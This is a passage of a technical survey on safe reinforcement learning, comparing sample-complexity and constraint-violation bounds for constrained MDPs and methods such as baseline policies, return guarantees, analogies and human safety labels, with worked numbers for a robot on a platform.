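Vaswani and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound, so no cleverer algorithm can improve the strict rate in the worst case by more than constants and logarithms. They construct a reference environment and S · A variants of it. Each variant changes the transition probability of a single state-action pair by a small amount, which is enough to change what the learner ought to do. A learner that has to succeed in all of them must sample every pair often enough to notice the change. (The bound carries over to online learning, as Liu and colleagues point out, because a simulator can generate any trajectory an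 online agent could have produced.)

The strict bound is worst for tight safety limits, which safety engineers prefer. Safety costs are never negative, so ζ can't exceed b. If the designer permits a 1% chance of falling, ζ is at most 0.01 even when a perfectly safe policy exists. With γ = 0.99, strictness then multiplies the required number of samples in the bound by at least 100 million. The real increase may be far smaller, since a robot falls at most once per trip while the theorem allows for costs that accumulate at every step, but the theorem doesn't guarantee a smaller increase.

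The algorithm needs ζ as an input, but a learner usually doesn't know it. Vaswani and colleagues show how to estimate it to within a factor of 2, using on the order of S · A / ((1 − γ)³ · ζ²) more queries.

### What the numbers come to for a small grid

The rates above hide their constants. HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues give an explicit count, for relaxed feasibility with a fixed horizon H:

256 · S² · A · H³ · log(12 · (N + 2) · S · A · H / δ) / ε².

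N is the number of constraints and the logarithm is natural. For a grid of 25 states with 4 actions, a horizon of 10 steps, one constraint, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is about 13.5 and the total is about 860 billion samples. The theorem requires ε to be below about 0.14 for a grid of this size. A simulator that returns a million transitions per second would take about ten days to generate the samples.

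Even then, an ε of 0.1 is far too loose for rare accidents. Reducing it to 0.001 requires 10,000 times as many samples, which increases the time from ten days to about 270 years.

Much of the published bound's size comes from the method of proof. A cruder argument gives a smaller number for the same grid. Suppose the estimated probability of any set of next states is wrong by at most η, for every state and action. At most 9 units of reward or cost remain after the first step, at most 8 after the second, and so on, so the total over the episode is wrong by at most 45η. For ε = 0.1, an error of 0.05 in the totals is small enough if the learner loosens the limit by 0.05. That requires η to be about 0.0011. By a standard inequality for estimated distributions, 10 million samples per state-action pair are enough, or a billion in all, which is less than 1/800 of the published bound. The crude count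 grows faster with the horizon, as H⁴ instead of H³, but this hardly matters on a ten-step grid.

The better rate of Vaswani and colleagues doesn't help here either. Filling in the constants from their proof for a grid of the same size, with γ = 0.9, gives roughly three trillion samples. Their rate is better by a factor of S, but with only 25 states that is too little to offset the larger constants.

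So these figures are poor estimates of how many samples a particular grid needs. The theorem has to cover the worst-case 25-state environment, and looseness in the proof raises the figures further. A practitioner can still use it to find, before the first query, a number of samples that is certainly sufficient, and to see what makes that number grow. Halving ε quadruples the count, and doubling the horizon multiplies it by a little more than eight. Going from one constraint to 100 raises it by only 26%.

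Checking the safety of an existing policy takes far fewer samples. If the total cost of a ten-step episode lies between 0 and 10, about 18,500 fresh simulated episodes, or 185,000 transitions, are enough to estimate the policy's average cost to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. This works for a policy from any source, including one that no theorem covers. It doesn't show that the policy is close to the best available, which is what most of the 860 billion samples are needed for. Both the check and the theorem apply only to the simulator, so neither detects errors in how it models the floor.

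### Constraints that must hold with certainty

The bounds so far are for limits on an average. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) studies a requirement that needs fewer samples, though it sounds harder to meet. Each transition does either one unit of damage or none, and the total over a run must stay within a whole-number budget with probability one.

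The two kinds of limit can lead to very different behavior. In one of their examples, an agent can move left any number of times, and each move earns a reward and causes one unit of damage. Moving right ends the episode. With a budget of 5, the best policy goes left exactly five times and then right. With a limit of 5 on the *expected* damage, the best policy that looks only at the current state goes left with probability 5/6 each time. Its damage averages 5 but exceeds 5 in about a third of the episodes. The example also shows why the agent needs memory to follow a budget, since it always decides from the same state and must count the damage so far to know when to stop.

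For each state and action, Castellano and colleagues compute the smallest remaining budget with which the agent can still be sure of staying within the limit. The recursion resembles the one for threats, but a maximum over possible next states replaces the average:

k(s, a) = max over possible s′ of [ damage(s, a, s′) + min over a′ of k(s′, a′) ].

Here damage(s, a, s′) is 1 if the transition can do any damage, and 0 otherwise. The agent may take an action only if k(s, a) is no more than its remaining budget. For the two-lane robot, with a fall as one unit of damage, k is 0 for going slow in M and 1 for every other state-action pair, including going fast in M, which may make the robot skid into L. With a budget of zero, the robot stays slow in M.

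As in the threat method, the safety computation comes first and ignores the reward. An earlier paper, *Assured RL* (Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada, 2020), makes the link explicit for a budget of zero, where a policy is safe with certainty exactly when its probability of ever making an unsafe transition is zero, which is a threat limit of zero.

The recursion uses only which transitions are possible and which of them can do damage. Their probabilities don't matter. The learner therefore doesn't have to measure anything precisely. It only has to see each possible transition once. Let μ be the smallest probability of any transition that can happen. The chance of missing a given transition in n samples is at most (1 − μ)ⁿ. There are at most 2S²A transitions to find, counting each next state with and without damage, so the chance of missing any of them is at most

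2S²A · (1 − μ)ⁿ.

This is below δ if n ≥ (1/μ) · log(2S²A/δ). With 100 states, 10 actions, δ = 0.05 and μ = 0.01, that is about 1,500 samples per pair, or 1.5 million in total. The formula does not depend on ε or the horizon. Without constants and logarithms, the count for this problem is S · A/μ = 100,000, while the relaxed bound with γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1 gives 100 million.

The saving depends on μ, which the designer has to know beforehand. If the rarest dangerous transition has a probability of one in a million, n rises to about 15 million per pair. If the designer wrongly assumes 0.01, the learner will probably never sample that transition and will treat the action as perfectly safe. The policy is certain to stay within the budget only if the samples included every transition that matters, and there is a chance of up to δ that they didn't.

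A budget of zero rules out an action with a one-in-a-billion chance of damage just as it rules out one that does damage half the time. On a floor where every step carries some tiny risk of a fall, no policy meets that budget, and the method can only report that none exists.

### Many constraints, large state spaces and endless tasks

Papers from 2025 and 2026 extend the results of Vaswani and colleagues to other settings. The table shows the total number of samples in each, again without constants and logarithms.

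| Setting | Relaxed feasibility | Strict feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| One constraint, finite table | SA / ((1 − γ)³ε²) | SA / ((1 − γ)⁵ε²ζ²) |
| m constraints, finite table | m · SA / ((1 − γ)³ε²) | m³ · SA / ((1 − γ)⁵ε²ζ²) |
| One constraint, d linear features | d² / ((1 − γ)⁴ε²) | d² / ((1 − γ)⁶ε²ζ²) |
| One constraint, long-run average | SA(B + K) / ε² | SA(B + K) / (ε²ζ²) |

The row for m constraints comes from *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos, 2025). Their solver keeps a separate λ for each constraint, and ζ becomes the most room that any policy can leave under its tightest constraint. Under relaxed feasibility, their sample count grows in proportion to m, whereas the count from HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues grows only with log m but has a factor of S² for the states. Buckley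 and colleagues argue that their bound is usually better, because people write constraints by hand and there are far more states than constraints.

The third row covers problems with too many states to query one by one. In *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model*, Liu, Yang and Vaswani (2025) describe each state-action pair by d numbers, its *features*, and assume that the transition probabilities, the reward and the safety cost are all linear functions of these numbers. The learner queries only about d pairs, chosen so that their features cover those of all the others, and extrapolates to the rest. The bound therefore doesn't depend on the number of states. A robot and eight carts can be in 10¹⁸ combinations of positions, but if 100 features were enough to describe how they move, d² would be only 10,000. The published version, Liu, Yang and Vaswani (2026),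 adds a lower bound for strict feasibility that is smaller than the upper bound by a single factor of 1/(1 − γ).

Linearity is a strong assumption for a safety problem. If the features don't distinguish a greasy square from a dry one, the learner will judge the greasy square by what happened on the dry one, and no number of samples will correct the mistake.

The last row is for a robot that works around the clock. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (Wei, Li and Yang, 2026) limits the average safety cost per step over an endless run instead of discounting. Two quantities replace the effective horizon. B bounds the expected number of steps before a policy settles into the states it will keep revisiting. K (H in the paper) bounds how much the starting state can affect the total reward or cost, relative to the long-run average. Since ε and ζ are now measured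 per step, on a scale from 0 to 1, strictness multiplies the sample count by 1/ζ², so a gap of 0.1 again multiplies it by 100.

In a revised version, Wei and colleagues state conditions on these results. The upper bounds assume a limit on how much a policy's value varies from one transition to the next, and the part of the lower bound that involves B covers only algorithms that sample every pair equally often. Their method also outputs a mixture of policies, from which the agent draws one at the start and follows it forever, so a robot that draws an unsafe policy will keep following it.

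Wagner, Witzman and Ong (2025), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives*, apply these average-reward results to constraints on the probability of danger. If the constraint limits the chance of ever entering an inescapable unsafe state, about B/ε² samples per pair are enough. They also consider tasks that must recur, such as returning to a charging station, and prove that these need about 1/p further samples per pair, where p is the smallest of certain transition probabilities. The reason is much the same as for constraints that must hold with certainty. A robot that finds its charger on one lap in a million will still find it infinitely often on an endless run, but a few thousand samples are unlikely to distinguish it from a robot that has no path to the charger.

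## Sample bounds when the agent learns from its own trajectories

Without a simulator, the agent can sample a state only by going there. Suppose, for example, that in each square of a ten-square corridor, one of four actions leads to the next square and the other three send the agent back to the start. A simulator supplies samples from the last square as easily as from the first, but an agent that picks actions at random gets through the corridor only about once in a million (4¹⁰) attempts. To collect data from the far end, it needs a policy that leads there, and it has to work out that policy from the data it already has.

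### Planning with the most favorable model

HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues pair their simulator method with an online algorithm called Online-CRL (for "constrained reinforcement learning"). The agent knows the reward and safety cost of every state and action and has to learn only the transition probabilities. Each episode goes as follows:

1. Estimate the probability of each transition by its share of the visits so far to that state and action.
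2. Form the set of models that fit the confidence intervals, as in the simulator method. The intervals narrow as visits accumulate. For an action the agent has never tried, they rule out nothing.
3. Find the policy and the model in this set that together give the most reward within the safety limit.
4. Follow that policy for H steps and add the observed transitions to the counts.

The planning step needs the extended linear program. An ordinary program multiplies occupancy measures by known transition probabilities. Here both are unknown, and a product of two unknowns isn't linear. The extended program therefore uses a single variable for the product: qₕ(s, a, s′) is the probability that the agent is in state s at step h, takes action a and moves to s′. If P̂ is the estimated transition probability and β is half the width of its interval, the condition

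(P̂ − β) · Σ_y qₕ(s, a, y) ≤ qₕ(s, a, s′) ≤ (P̂ + β) · Σ_y qₕ(s, a, y)

is linear. The sum over all next states y is the probability of taking action a in state s at step h. For a grid of 25 squares with 4 actions and 10 steps, the program has 25,000 variables, and the agent solves a new one before every episode.

The robot gets through the corridor because it plans optimistically. Until it has tried the actions at the far end, the set includes models in which they lead to a large reward, so the plan goes there. Optimistic planning also takes the robot to the ledge, because before the first trip the set includes a model in which fast steps in lane L never end in a fall, and the planner can choose that one.

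HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the policy is within ε of the best reward and exceeds no safety limit by more than ε in all but about

S² · A · H² / ε²

episodes, leaving out constants and logarithms. The bad episodes can come at any time, and the theorem puts no limit on how dangerous each one is.

The agent doesn't have to learn about every state. The proof leaves out any state-action pair that the current policy visits fewer than ε/(4HS) times per episode on average. An error at such a pair changes the total by at most H per visit, so S such pairs contribute at most ε/4. On the 25-square grid with ε = 0.1, the cutoff is one visit per 10,000 episodes.

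For a grid of this size, with the constants from the proof, one constraint and δ = 0.05, the bound allows about 10¹⁸ bad episodes, which would take more than 30 billion years at one episode per second. That number is too large to be useful, but the bound does show how the count grows. For example, halving ε roughly quadruples it.

### Three grid experiments

HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues compared Online-CRL with their simulator method on three small grids. On a 3×3 grid and a 5×5 grid, the agent earned one point for reaching a goal square in time, and the constraint limited how often it could move right. On another 3×3 grid, one square was bad and the limit on entering it was zero.

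Averaged over 25 runs, both methods reached the optimal reward. Online-CRL was closer to it throughout and violated the constraints less, despite using fewer samples. HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues suggest this is because the online agent often samples the state-action pairs that matter, so it resolves the important uncertainties quickly. Their simulator method samples every pair equally often, including pairs that no good policy would use.

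This compares two sampling plans more than two kinds of access, because a learner with a simulator could start every run at the starting state, follow the same policies as Online-CRL and get the same results. The grids were also easy to explore, unlike the corridor, and a mistake did little damage. The agent was more likely to move on from the bad square than from other squares, whereas a robot that has fallen off a ledge can't get back up.

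### Removing a factor of S

The bound for Online-CRL contains S² because, as in the simulator proof, the model must be accurate for every possible policy at once. Liu and colleagues reduce the S² to S.

Sample bounds are harder to prove here because the policy and the model come from the same data. If the samples happen to make a greasy square look dry, the planner tends to choose a policy that crosses it. The policy therefore tends to visit squares where the model is wrong, so a proof can't treat the model's errors as independent of the policy.

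Without a safety limit, planning backward from the last step avoids much of this problem. If the agent keeps separate estimates for each step, its plan for steps 6 to 10 doesn't depend on its estimates for step 5, so the errors at step 5 are independent of the values they affect. A safety limit breaks this independence, because how much risk the agent can take at step 6 depends on how much it has taken at step 5.

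Liu and colleagues restore most of the independence by subtracting λ times the safety cost from the reward. For a fixed λ, the problem has no constraint and the agent can plan backward again. But λ still depends on all the data, so they round it to a grid, as Vaswani and colleagues do, and prove the result for each value separately. The grid has on the order of H⁴/ε⁴ values, or 100 million for H = 10 and ε = 0.1. This requires few extra samples because the sample count grows only with the logarithm of the number of values, which is about 18 in this example.

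The proof also has to cover every pattern of visit counts that could arise during learning. If the model changed after every episode, the number of patterns would grow exponentially with the number of episodes. Liu and colleagues therefore update the estimate for a state-action pair only when its visit count doubles, using only the data since the last update. After 1,024 visits to a pair at a given step, the estimate stays the same until visit 2,048, regardless of any falls in between.

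The algorithm uses *bonuses* instead of a confidence set. It adds a bonus to the estimated reward of each action and subtracts one from the estimated safety cost, but keeps the estimated total cost from falling below zero. Both bonuses shrink as the number of visits grows. The agent therefore overestimates the reward of unfamiliar actions and underestimates their safety cost.

Suppose a fall on the 25-square grid counts as 1 in the danger estimate and ends the episode, and the robot learns for ten million episodes. With the paper's constants, the bonus then keeps the estimated danger of an action at zero until the robot has tried it at least 30,000 times in the same state at the same step. An action that causes a fall one time in ten would by then have caused about 3,000 falls. A practitioner would surely use smaller bonuses, but the theorem doesn't cover them.

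Because the agent underrates costs, Liu and colleagues also shift the safety limit. For relaxed feasibility they raise it by ε/2. For strict feasibility they lower it by

Δ = ζ · ε / (2H),

where ζ is the Slater constant. The margin is small for the same reason as with a simulator.

Before each episode, the solver produces a long series of policies, and the agent draws one of them at random. At the end, the algorithm returns a mixture of the policies from all K episodes. The sample bound then follows from a short calculation. Over K episodes, the total loss of reward and the total estimation error in the safety cost both grow roughly as √(SAH³K). Dividing by K gives the average error of the mixture, √(SAH³/K), which falls to ε after about

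S · A · H³ / ε²

episodes. Strict feasibility requires an error of about Δ instead of ε. This multiplies the count by H²/ζ², again leaving out constants, and gives

S · A · H⁵ / (ε² · ζ²).

### From episodes to transitions

The table converts these bounds from episodes to transitions so they can be compared with the simulator bounds. It omits constants and logarithms and uses H for the effective horizon in the discounted bounds of Vaswani and colleagues.

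| Method | Access | Episodes | Transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, relaxed | Simulator | – | S²AH³ / ε² |
| Online-CRL, relaxed | Online | S²AH² / ε² | S²AH³ / ε² |
| Vaswani and colleagues, relaxed | Simulator | – | SAH³ / ε² |
| Liu and colleagues, relaxed | Online | SAH³ / ε² | SAH⁴ / ε² |
| Vaswani and colleagues, strict | Simulator | – | SAH⁵ / (ε²ζ²) |
| Liu and colleagues, strict | Online | SAH⁵ / (ε²ζ²) | SAH⁶ / (ε²ζ²) |

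Online-CRL's sample bounds match those of its simulator counterpart once a difference in setting is accounted for. The bounds of Liu and colleagues are higher than those of Vaswani and colleagues by a factor of H because Liu and colleagues let the transition probabilities change from step to step. The learner then has S · A · H distributions to learn instead of S · A, and it would have to sample the additional ones even with a simulator. This generality wastes samples for a robot on an unchanging floor, because the robot has to learn separately how slippery a square is at step 3 and at step 4, and it may fall at both steps.

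The simulator lower bound for strict feasibility also holds for online learners, because anyone with a simulator could run an online algorithm on it. Liu and colleagues convert the lower bound of Vaswani and colleagues, which counts transitions, to SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) episodes without giving a derivation. Each episode has H transitions, so SAH⁵ transitions make only SAH⁴ episodes, and the missing factor of H must come from the step-dependent probabilities.

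### Samples are not harm

Liu and colleagues conclude that online learning is "as easy as learning with a generative model". This is true of the number of samples, up to constant and logarithmic factors. But a real fall does harm that a simulated one doesn't, and the theorem for strict feasibility permits a great deal of harm before the agent has a safe policy.

Take the 25-square grid again, with ε = 0.1 and ζ = 1, so that Δ = 0.005. Apart from constants, logarithms and the solver's own error, the bound on the net excess cost after K episodes is

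√(SAH³K) − K · Δ.

This rises to 5 million units of cost after the first billion episodes and returns to zero only after four billion. The true excess may be much smaller, but the guarantee of zero violation allows an excess that large during learning.

The returned policy is a uniform mixture of the policies from all the episodes, so its expected cost is the average expected cost during learning. If the early episodes were dangerous, the later ones must have been cautious enough to offset them. The mixture still contains the dangerous policies. In the example, a quarter of the draws would select a policy from the first billion episodes.

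HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues warn that a system trained by their method could spend a small fraction of its time in harmful states, because the limit applies only to an average. In a power grid, this might be enough to trip the breakers.

### Forbidding cautious episodes from offsetting dangerous ones

Liu and colleagues' violation measure lets a cautious episode cancel a dangerous one. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta call this "error cancellations" in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020). They prove that the stricter total, which counts only the excesses, grows no faster than about √K for two algorithms based on linear programming. For two faster algorithms that adjust λ during learning, they could bound only the total with cancellations.

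Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) point out in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* that if a vehicle hits a wall in one episode, driving very carefully in the next does not undo the damage.

This offsetting happens in practice because λ tends to overshoot, which makes the agent alternate between unsafe and overly cautious policies. Müller and colleagues ran the standard method on randomly generated problems with five states, five actions and five steps, where reward and safety conflicted. Its average error shrank, but it kept violating the constraint throughout the run. Changing the learning rate changed how fast the policy oscillated but not how widely.

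In the algorithm of Liu and colleagues, the same swings occur inside the solver. Because the agent draws a policy from a mixture before each episode, the episode's *expected* cost can be close to the limit even if the drawn policy is unsafe. The stricter measure wouldn't detect this either, since it also uses the mixture's expected cost.

Müller and colleagues dampen the swings by adding two terms to the objective, one that favors more random policies and one that discourages extreme values of λ. They prove that the total excess then grows no faster than about K^0.93, even without cancellations. The average excess per episode therefore goes to zero, but under this bound, halving it takes about 20,000 times as many episodes. The method did much better in their simulations, but with hand-tuned settings instead of those in the theorem.

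*Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (Stradi, Marchesi and Castiglioni, 2024) improves the rate to √K with an efficient method of the same general type, so halving the average violation takes only four times as many episodes. Such a bound also limits how often the agent is unsafe. Ignoring constants, at most √K/ε episodes can exceed the limit by ε or more. For a million episodes and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000, or 1%.

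Zuo, Wang and He (2026), in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, prove the stronger result that the total excess stays nearly constant however long the agent learns. Their algorithm aims below the limit by a margin that starts large and shrinks slowly. In earlier work that allowed cancellations, the margins only had to cover the errors in total. In this algorithm, the margin has to shrink no faster than the error, so that each later episode's margin covers that episode's own error. As a result, the total shortfall in reward grows as K^(5/6) instead of √K.

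A nearly constant bound on violation can still be very large, because the proof allows the largest possible violation in every episode of an initial phase whose length grows as H⁹. For H = 10, that is a billion episodes before counting further factors for the numbers of states and actions. In experiments on random problems with 20 states and five steps, the violation stayed near zero almost from the start. But Zuo and colleagues had divided the theorem's margin by 100,000 because it was too conservative, so the experiments do not test the version they analyzed.

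A faster start can matter more than a better rate. *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) compares methods for choosing among controllers by how much they exceed the safety limit in total, without letting safer episodes offset violations. It reports that, on a task with a quadrotor drone, the older methods took about 10,000 episodes to settle and more than half of their violation occurred in that phase, while the new method settled within 1,000 episodes.

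Low costs at some steps can also offset a high cost at another step within the same episode. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) rules this out by limiting the cost at every step. It still permits violations while the agent explores, and bounds only their total.

### What the agent must know beforehand

Liu and colleagues are inconsistent about how much prior knowledge their method needs. When discussing related work, they say they assume a known safe policy whose true safety cost is also known. But their algorithm takes no such policy as input, and the agent never follows one. The inputs do include the reward function, the cost function and the Slater constant ζ.

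None of the theorem's settings depends on ζ for relaxed feasibility, but for strict feasibility ζ determines the margin Δ and several solver settings. If a known safe policy has a cost 0.3 below the limit, ζ is at least 0.3, and the designer can use that figure, though doing so requires more samples. Liu and colleagues may have this approach in mind. Without such a policy, the agent would have to estimate ζ from real trajectories, since it has no simulator to query.

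An agent that only has to keep its total excess growing slowly doesn't need any room under the limit. In *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints*, Stradi, Chiefari and colleagues (2025) prove a √K bound without cancellations that holds even when no policy is strictly below the limit. This covers a limit of zero falls, where ζ is necessarily zero and the strict bound of Liu and colleagues doesn't apply.

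None of this prevents unsafe actions in the first episodes. As Müller and colleagues note, an agent that knows neither the transitions nor the safety costs can't tell that an action is unsafe until it has tried it. In the setting of Liu and colleagues, the agent knows the cost of a fall but not which actions lead to one, so it has the same problem. It could follow a known safe policy while it learns, but Liu and colleagues' algorithm would use that policy only to choose a value for ζ.

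## Harm during learning and the prior knowledge that prevents it

Suppose the platform has a ramp that the robot has never used. In one world the ramp is solid and would shorten every later trip, and in another it collapses and destroys the robot. The two worlds are otherwise identical, so until the robot drives onto the ramp, its observations have the same probabilities in both. It therefore has the same probability q of trying the ramp in both worlds, and in the second, q is also the probability that it is destroyed. If q is zero, the robot never benefits from a solid ramp. No number of samples from the rest of the platform would help it tell the two worlds apart.

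*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) calls a version of this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. The paper points out that some theorems avoid the problem only because they compare the agent with the best policy available from its current state. A robot that has fallen off the ledge and broken then counts as successful, because no policy could do better from there.

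Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, put numbers on the dilemma. In a simple case of their theorem, an agent decides 1,000 times whether to act or abstain. In one world each action earns 1, and in the other each costs 999. Abstaining always earns zero, and a fair coin decides which world the agent is in. If it ever acts, it loses at least 499.5 on average compared with the best policy for its world. If it never acts, it loses 500 on average. (The last line of their proof multiplies the result by a probability that could be zero, but the averaging argument works without that factor.)

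To stay safe from the first step, a learner therefore needs knowledge that rules out the bad world or connects the ramp to something it can safely observe.

### A known safe policy

The designer may already have a policy that is safe but earns little reward, such as driving slowly everywhere. Let b₀ be the expected safety cost of this baseline and b the limit on that cost. The agent learns nothing about the ramp by following the baseline, but the margin b − b₀ lets it try the ramp occasionally while keeping its expected safety cost within the limit.

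Suppose the limit is a fall on 1% of trips and the baseline falls on 0.2%. If the agent assumes that the ramp always collapses, it can use the ramp on a share w of its trips as long as

(1 − w) · 0.002 + w · 1 ≤ 0.01.

This allows the agent to try the ramp on about one trip in 125. With a baseline that falls on 0.9% of trips, the agent can try it on only about one in 990, so it learns about the ramp roughly eight times more slowly. The baseline only keeps q small on each trip, so the ramp may still destroy the robot, and the next trip would then need a new one.

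Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, turned this idea into an algorithm called OptPess-LP:

1. Estimate the transition probabilities, rewards and safety costs from the data so far.
2. Add a penalty to the estimated safety cost of each action and a bonus to its estimated reward. Both shrink as the agent tries the action more often.
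3. Follow the baseline until its own penalized cost is below the midpoint between b₀ and b.
4. From then on, choose the policy with the highest estimated reward, bonus included, among all those whose penalized cost is at most b.

The online algorithms in the previous section underestimate the costs of unfamiliar actions, while this one overestimates them. With probability at least 1 − δ, the policy in every episode has a true expected cost of at most b. In exchange, the agent gives up some reward. Apart from constants, logarithms and a term that hardly grows with the number of episodes K, the bound on its total shortfall is

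H³ · √(S³AK) / (b − b₀).

Halving the margin doubles this bound, so the agent needs four times as many episodes to reach the same average shortfall.

Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021), in *DOPE*, replace S³ with S² under the square root. Their agent is still pessimistic about safety costs, but it also plans with the most favorable transition model that fits the data, which makes it explore more. The dependence on the margin stays the same. They also state how long the agent must follow the baseline before it can begin to explore:

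S² · A · H⁴ / (b − b₀)² episodes,

without constants and logarithms. For the 25-square grid with 4 actions and 10 steps, that is 25 million episodes if the margin is 1. With the margin of 0.008 from the ramp example, it is about 390 billion.

In simulations of a three-state ring and a media-streaming service, neither DOPE nor OptPess-LP exceeded the limit. OptPess-LP followed the baseline for a long time, while DOPE left it sooner and earned more reward. But the limits in these tasks applied to minor things, such as use of a faster connection, and the margins were 2.4 and 4 units, compared with at most 0.01 for a 1% limit on falls. Although the bound gets worse as the margin shrinks, Bura and colleagues found that less cautious baselines gave somewhat better results, probably because these baselines earn more reward while the agent still relies on them.

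*Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2024) also guarantees that the agent respects unknown constraints while it learns. According to *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), this guarantee requires the same three things as the 2021 method: a policy known to be strictly safe, a reset after each episode and observable safety costs.

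In practice, the baseline is the weak point, because someone has to watch a great many trips to establish that it is safe enough, and the result applies only to the floor, wheels and loads of those trips. SOOPER, a later method, uses policies trained in simulation as baselines, so its safety depends on the simulator's accuracy. Neither theorem covers a limit of zero, because that limit leaves no margin.

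For a designer who knows that some policy has cost b₀ but not which one, Liu, Zhou and colleagues prove only that the total excess cost stays below a fixed limit however long the agent learns. In this total, cautious episodes can offset dangerous ones. On the 25-square grid with a margin of 1, the limit is more than six billion units of cost, again leaving out constants and logarithms.

### Being able to return

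*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) bases its definition of safety on the kind of caution people use. A skier avoids a valley with no lift out, and a driver who wants to practice on snow might first drive slowly to a wide open space. An exploration policy is safe at level 0.9 if there is a return policy that would bring the agent home with probability at least 0.9 after it is recalled at a random moment. This probability is averaged over the agent's *belief*, the probabilities it assigns to different possible transition models.

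A safe policy and an unsafe one can share an action, so a list of safe actions is not enough, and the definition therefore applies to whole policies. Moldovan and Abbeel describe two further pitfalls.

Checking that a way home exists in every possible world is not enough to keep a robot safe. Suppose the robot considers two maps equally likely, and the only way back is up on one and left on the other. A way home exists on both maps, but the robot doesn't know which way to go, and the wrong choice may leave it stranded. The definition of safety therefore requires a single return policy that works well enough across the robot's whole belief.

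The other is to plan with average transition probabilities. Suppose a robot's way home leads through a gate that has a 90% chance of being open and is otherwise permanently locked. In the average model, each attempt to pass has a separate 90% chance of success, so a robot that keeps trying is certain to get through eventually, whereas its actual chance is 90% no matter how often it tries.

Deciding whether any policy meets the definition is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a stricter condition that is easier to compute. They plan with the average model but subtract a penalty for each uncertain transition. For the gate, the penalty is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18 per attempt, which lowers the estimated chance of getting home to 80%. The estimated chance of failure is then 20%, twice the true 10%, so the agent is safe but sometimes refuses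 trips it could have made.

The method was tested on a simulated Mars rover that could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees. When required to keep at least a 98% chance of being able to return, the rover learned more than twice as much about the terrain as one with no safety condition, which soon got stuck in a crater. A rover that planned with average probabilities did as badly as the one with no safety condition. A safety condition can therefore speed up learning in an environment with traps. However, the rover that learned the most was required to keep only a 70% chance of being able to return.

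The rover avoids the two-worlds problem because it can assess a slope before driving onto it. It starts with a map made from orbit, measures nearby heights from a distance and has a model of how slope affects its movement. If a gentle slope turns out to be loose sand, the model is wrong and the guarantee fails. The definition also leaves out harm that doesn't prevent a return, such as knocking someone down.

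### Practicing on something similar

*Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter, 2020) introduces an algorithm called Analogous Safe-state Exploration with the example of a tightrope walker, who can practice on a wire close to the ground. On the platform, the robot could practice fast steps in the middle, where a skid does no damage, and apply what it learns to the same flooring near the ledge.

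The designer supplies *analogies*, which match up the possible outcomes of any two state-action pairs and limit how much the probabilities of matched outcomes can differ. For example, "slides one square to the right" in the middle corresponds to the same outcome near the edge, although only the slide near the edge can end in a fall. The agent also starts with a set of safe states and actions among which it can move freely, and it knows which actions are immediately dangerous. It has to learn which harmless-looking actions lead to states where every option is dangerous.

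The agent first plans an optimistic route to the reward. If it can't yet show that the route is safe, it looks for familiar actions that resemble the unproven ones and practices those. It adds a new action to the safe set only when it can show a safe way back from every state the action might lead to.

Approximate similarity can establish that an outcome is impossible because the proof, like the method of Castellano and colleagues, relies on a known minimum probability for any possible transition, here called τ. Suppose τ is 0.04 and the robot has established that a step in the middle never makes it slide two squares. If the probabilities near the edge differ from those in the middle by at most τ/4, or 0.01, the probability of a two-square slide there is at most 0.01. Since no possible transition has a probability below 0.04, the probability of that slide must be zero.

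Roderick and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never takes a dangerous action, however long it runs. This guarantee is much stronger than a limit on the average cost of an episode. They also bound the number of steps on which the agent does clearly worse than the best safe policy, but the bound is loose. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, it requires more than 100 million samples of each state-action pair on a 25-square grid, ignoring constant factors.

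Experiments compared the algorithm with three standard exploration methods on a grid of islands and in a simple platform game. The standard methods entered between 85 and 5,016 unsafe states on average on the grid and between 83 and 768 in the game, while the algorithm entered none. All the methods had the same analogies, so knowing what is similar did not by itself keep the agents safe. They also had to avoid actions whose safety they hadn't yet established.

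These experiments were designed so that the analogies held. On a real platform, years of heavy loads might have loosened the boards along the edge without changing how they looked. The robot could then practice perfectly in the middle and still fall at the edge. Setting τ too high would be just as dangerous.

### Asking a person

A designer can let the agent ask a person which actions are safe, instead of writing down analogies beforehand. *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Bennett, Misra and Kallus, 2022) assumes that a person can label an action in a given state as safe or unsafe. The agent asks only between episodes and only about states it has visited, so nobody has to supervise it in real time.

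The SABRE algorithm starts with a set of candidate safety rules, one of which must be correct. Suppose each rule says that a step toward the ledge is safe beyond some distance, and a person has labeled the step safe at 60 centimeters and unsafe at 20. Every cutoff between those distances fits both labels. SABRE looks for states where the remaining rules disagree, using only actions that all of them permit. The robot can therefore step from 60 centimeters to 40, but must then stay put or turn back. After the episode, the person labels a further step from 40 centimeters, which rules out about half of the remaining cutoffs. Once the robot is unlikely to encounter such disagreements, it seeks reward using the policies known to be safe.

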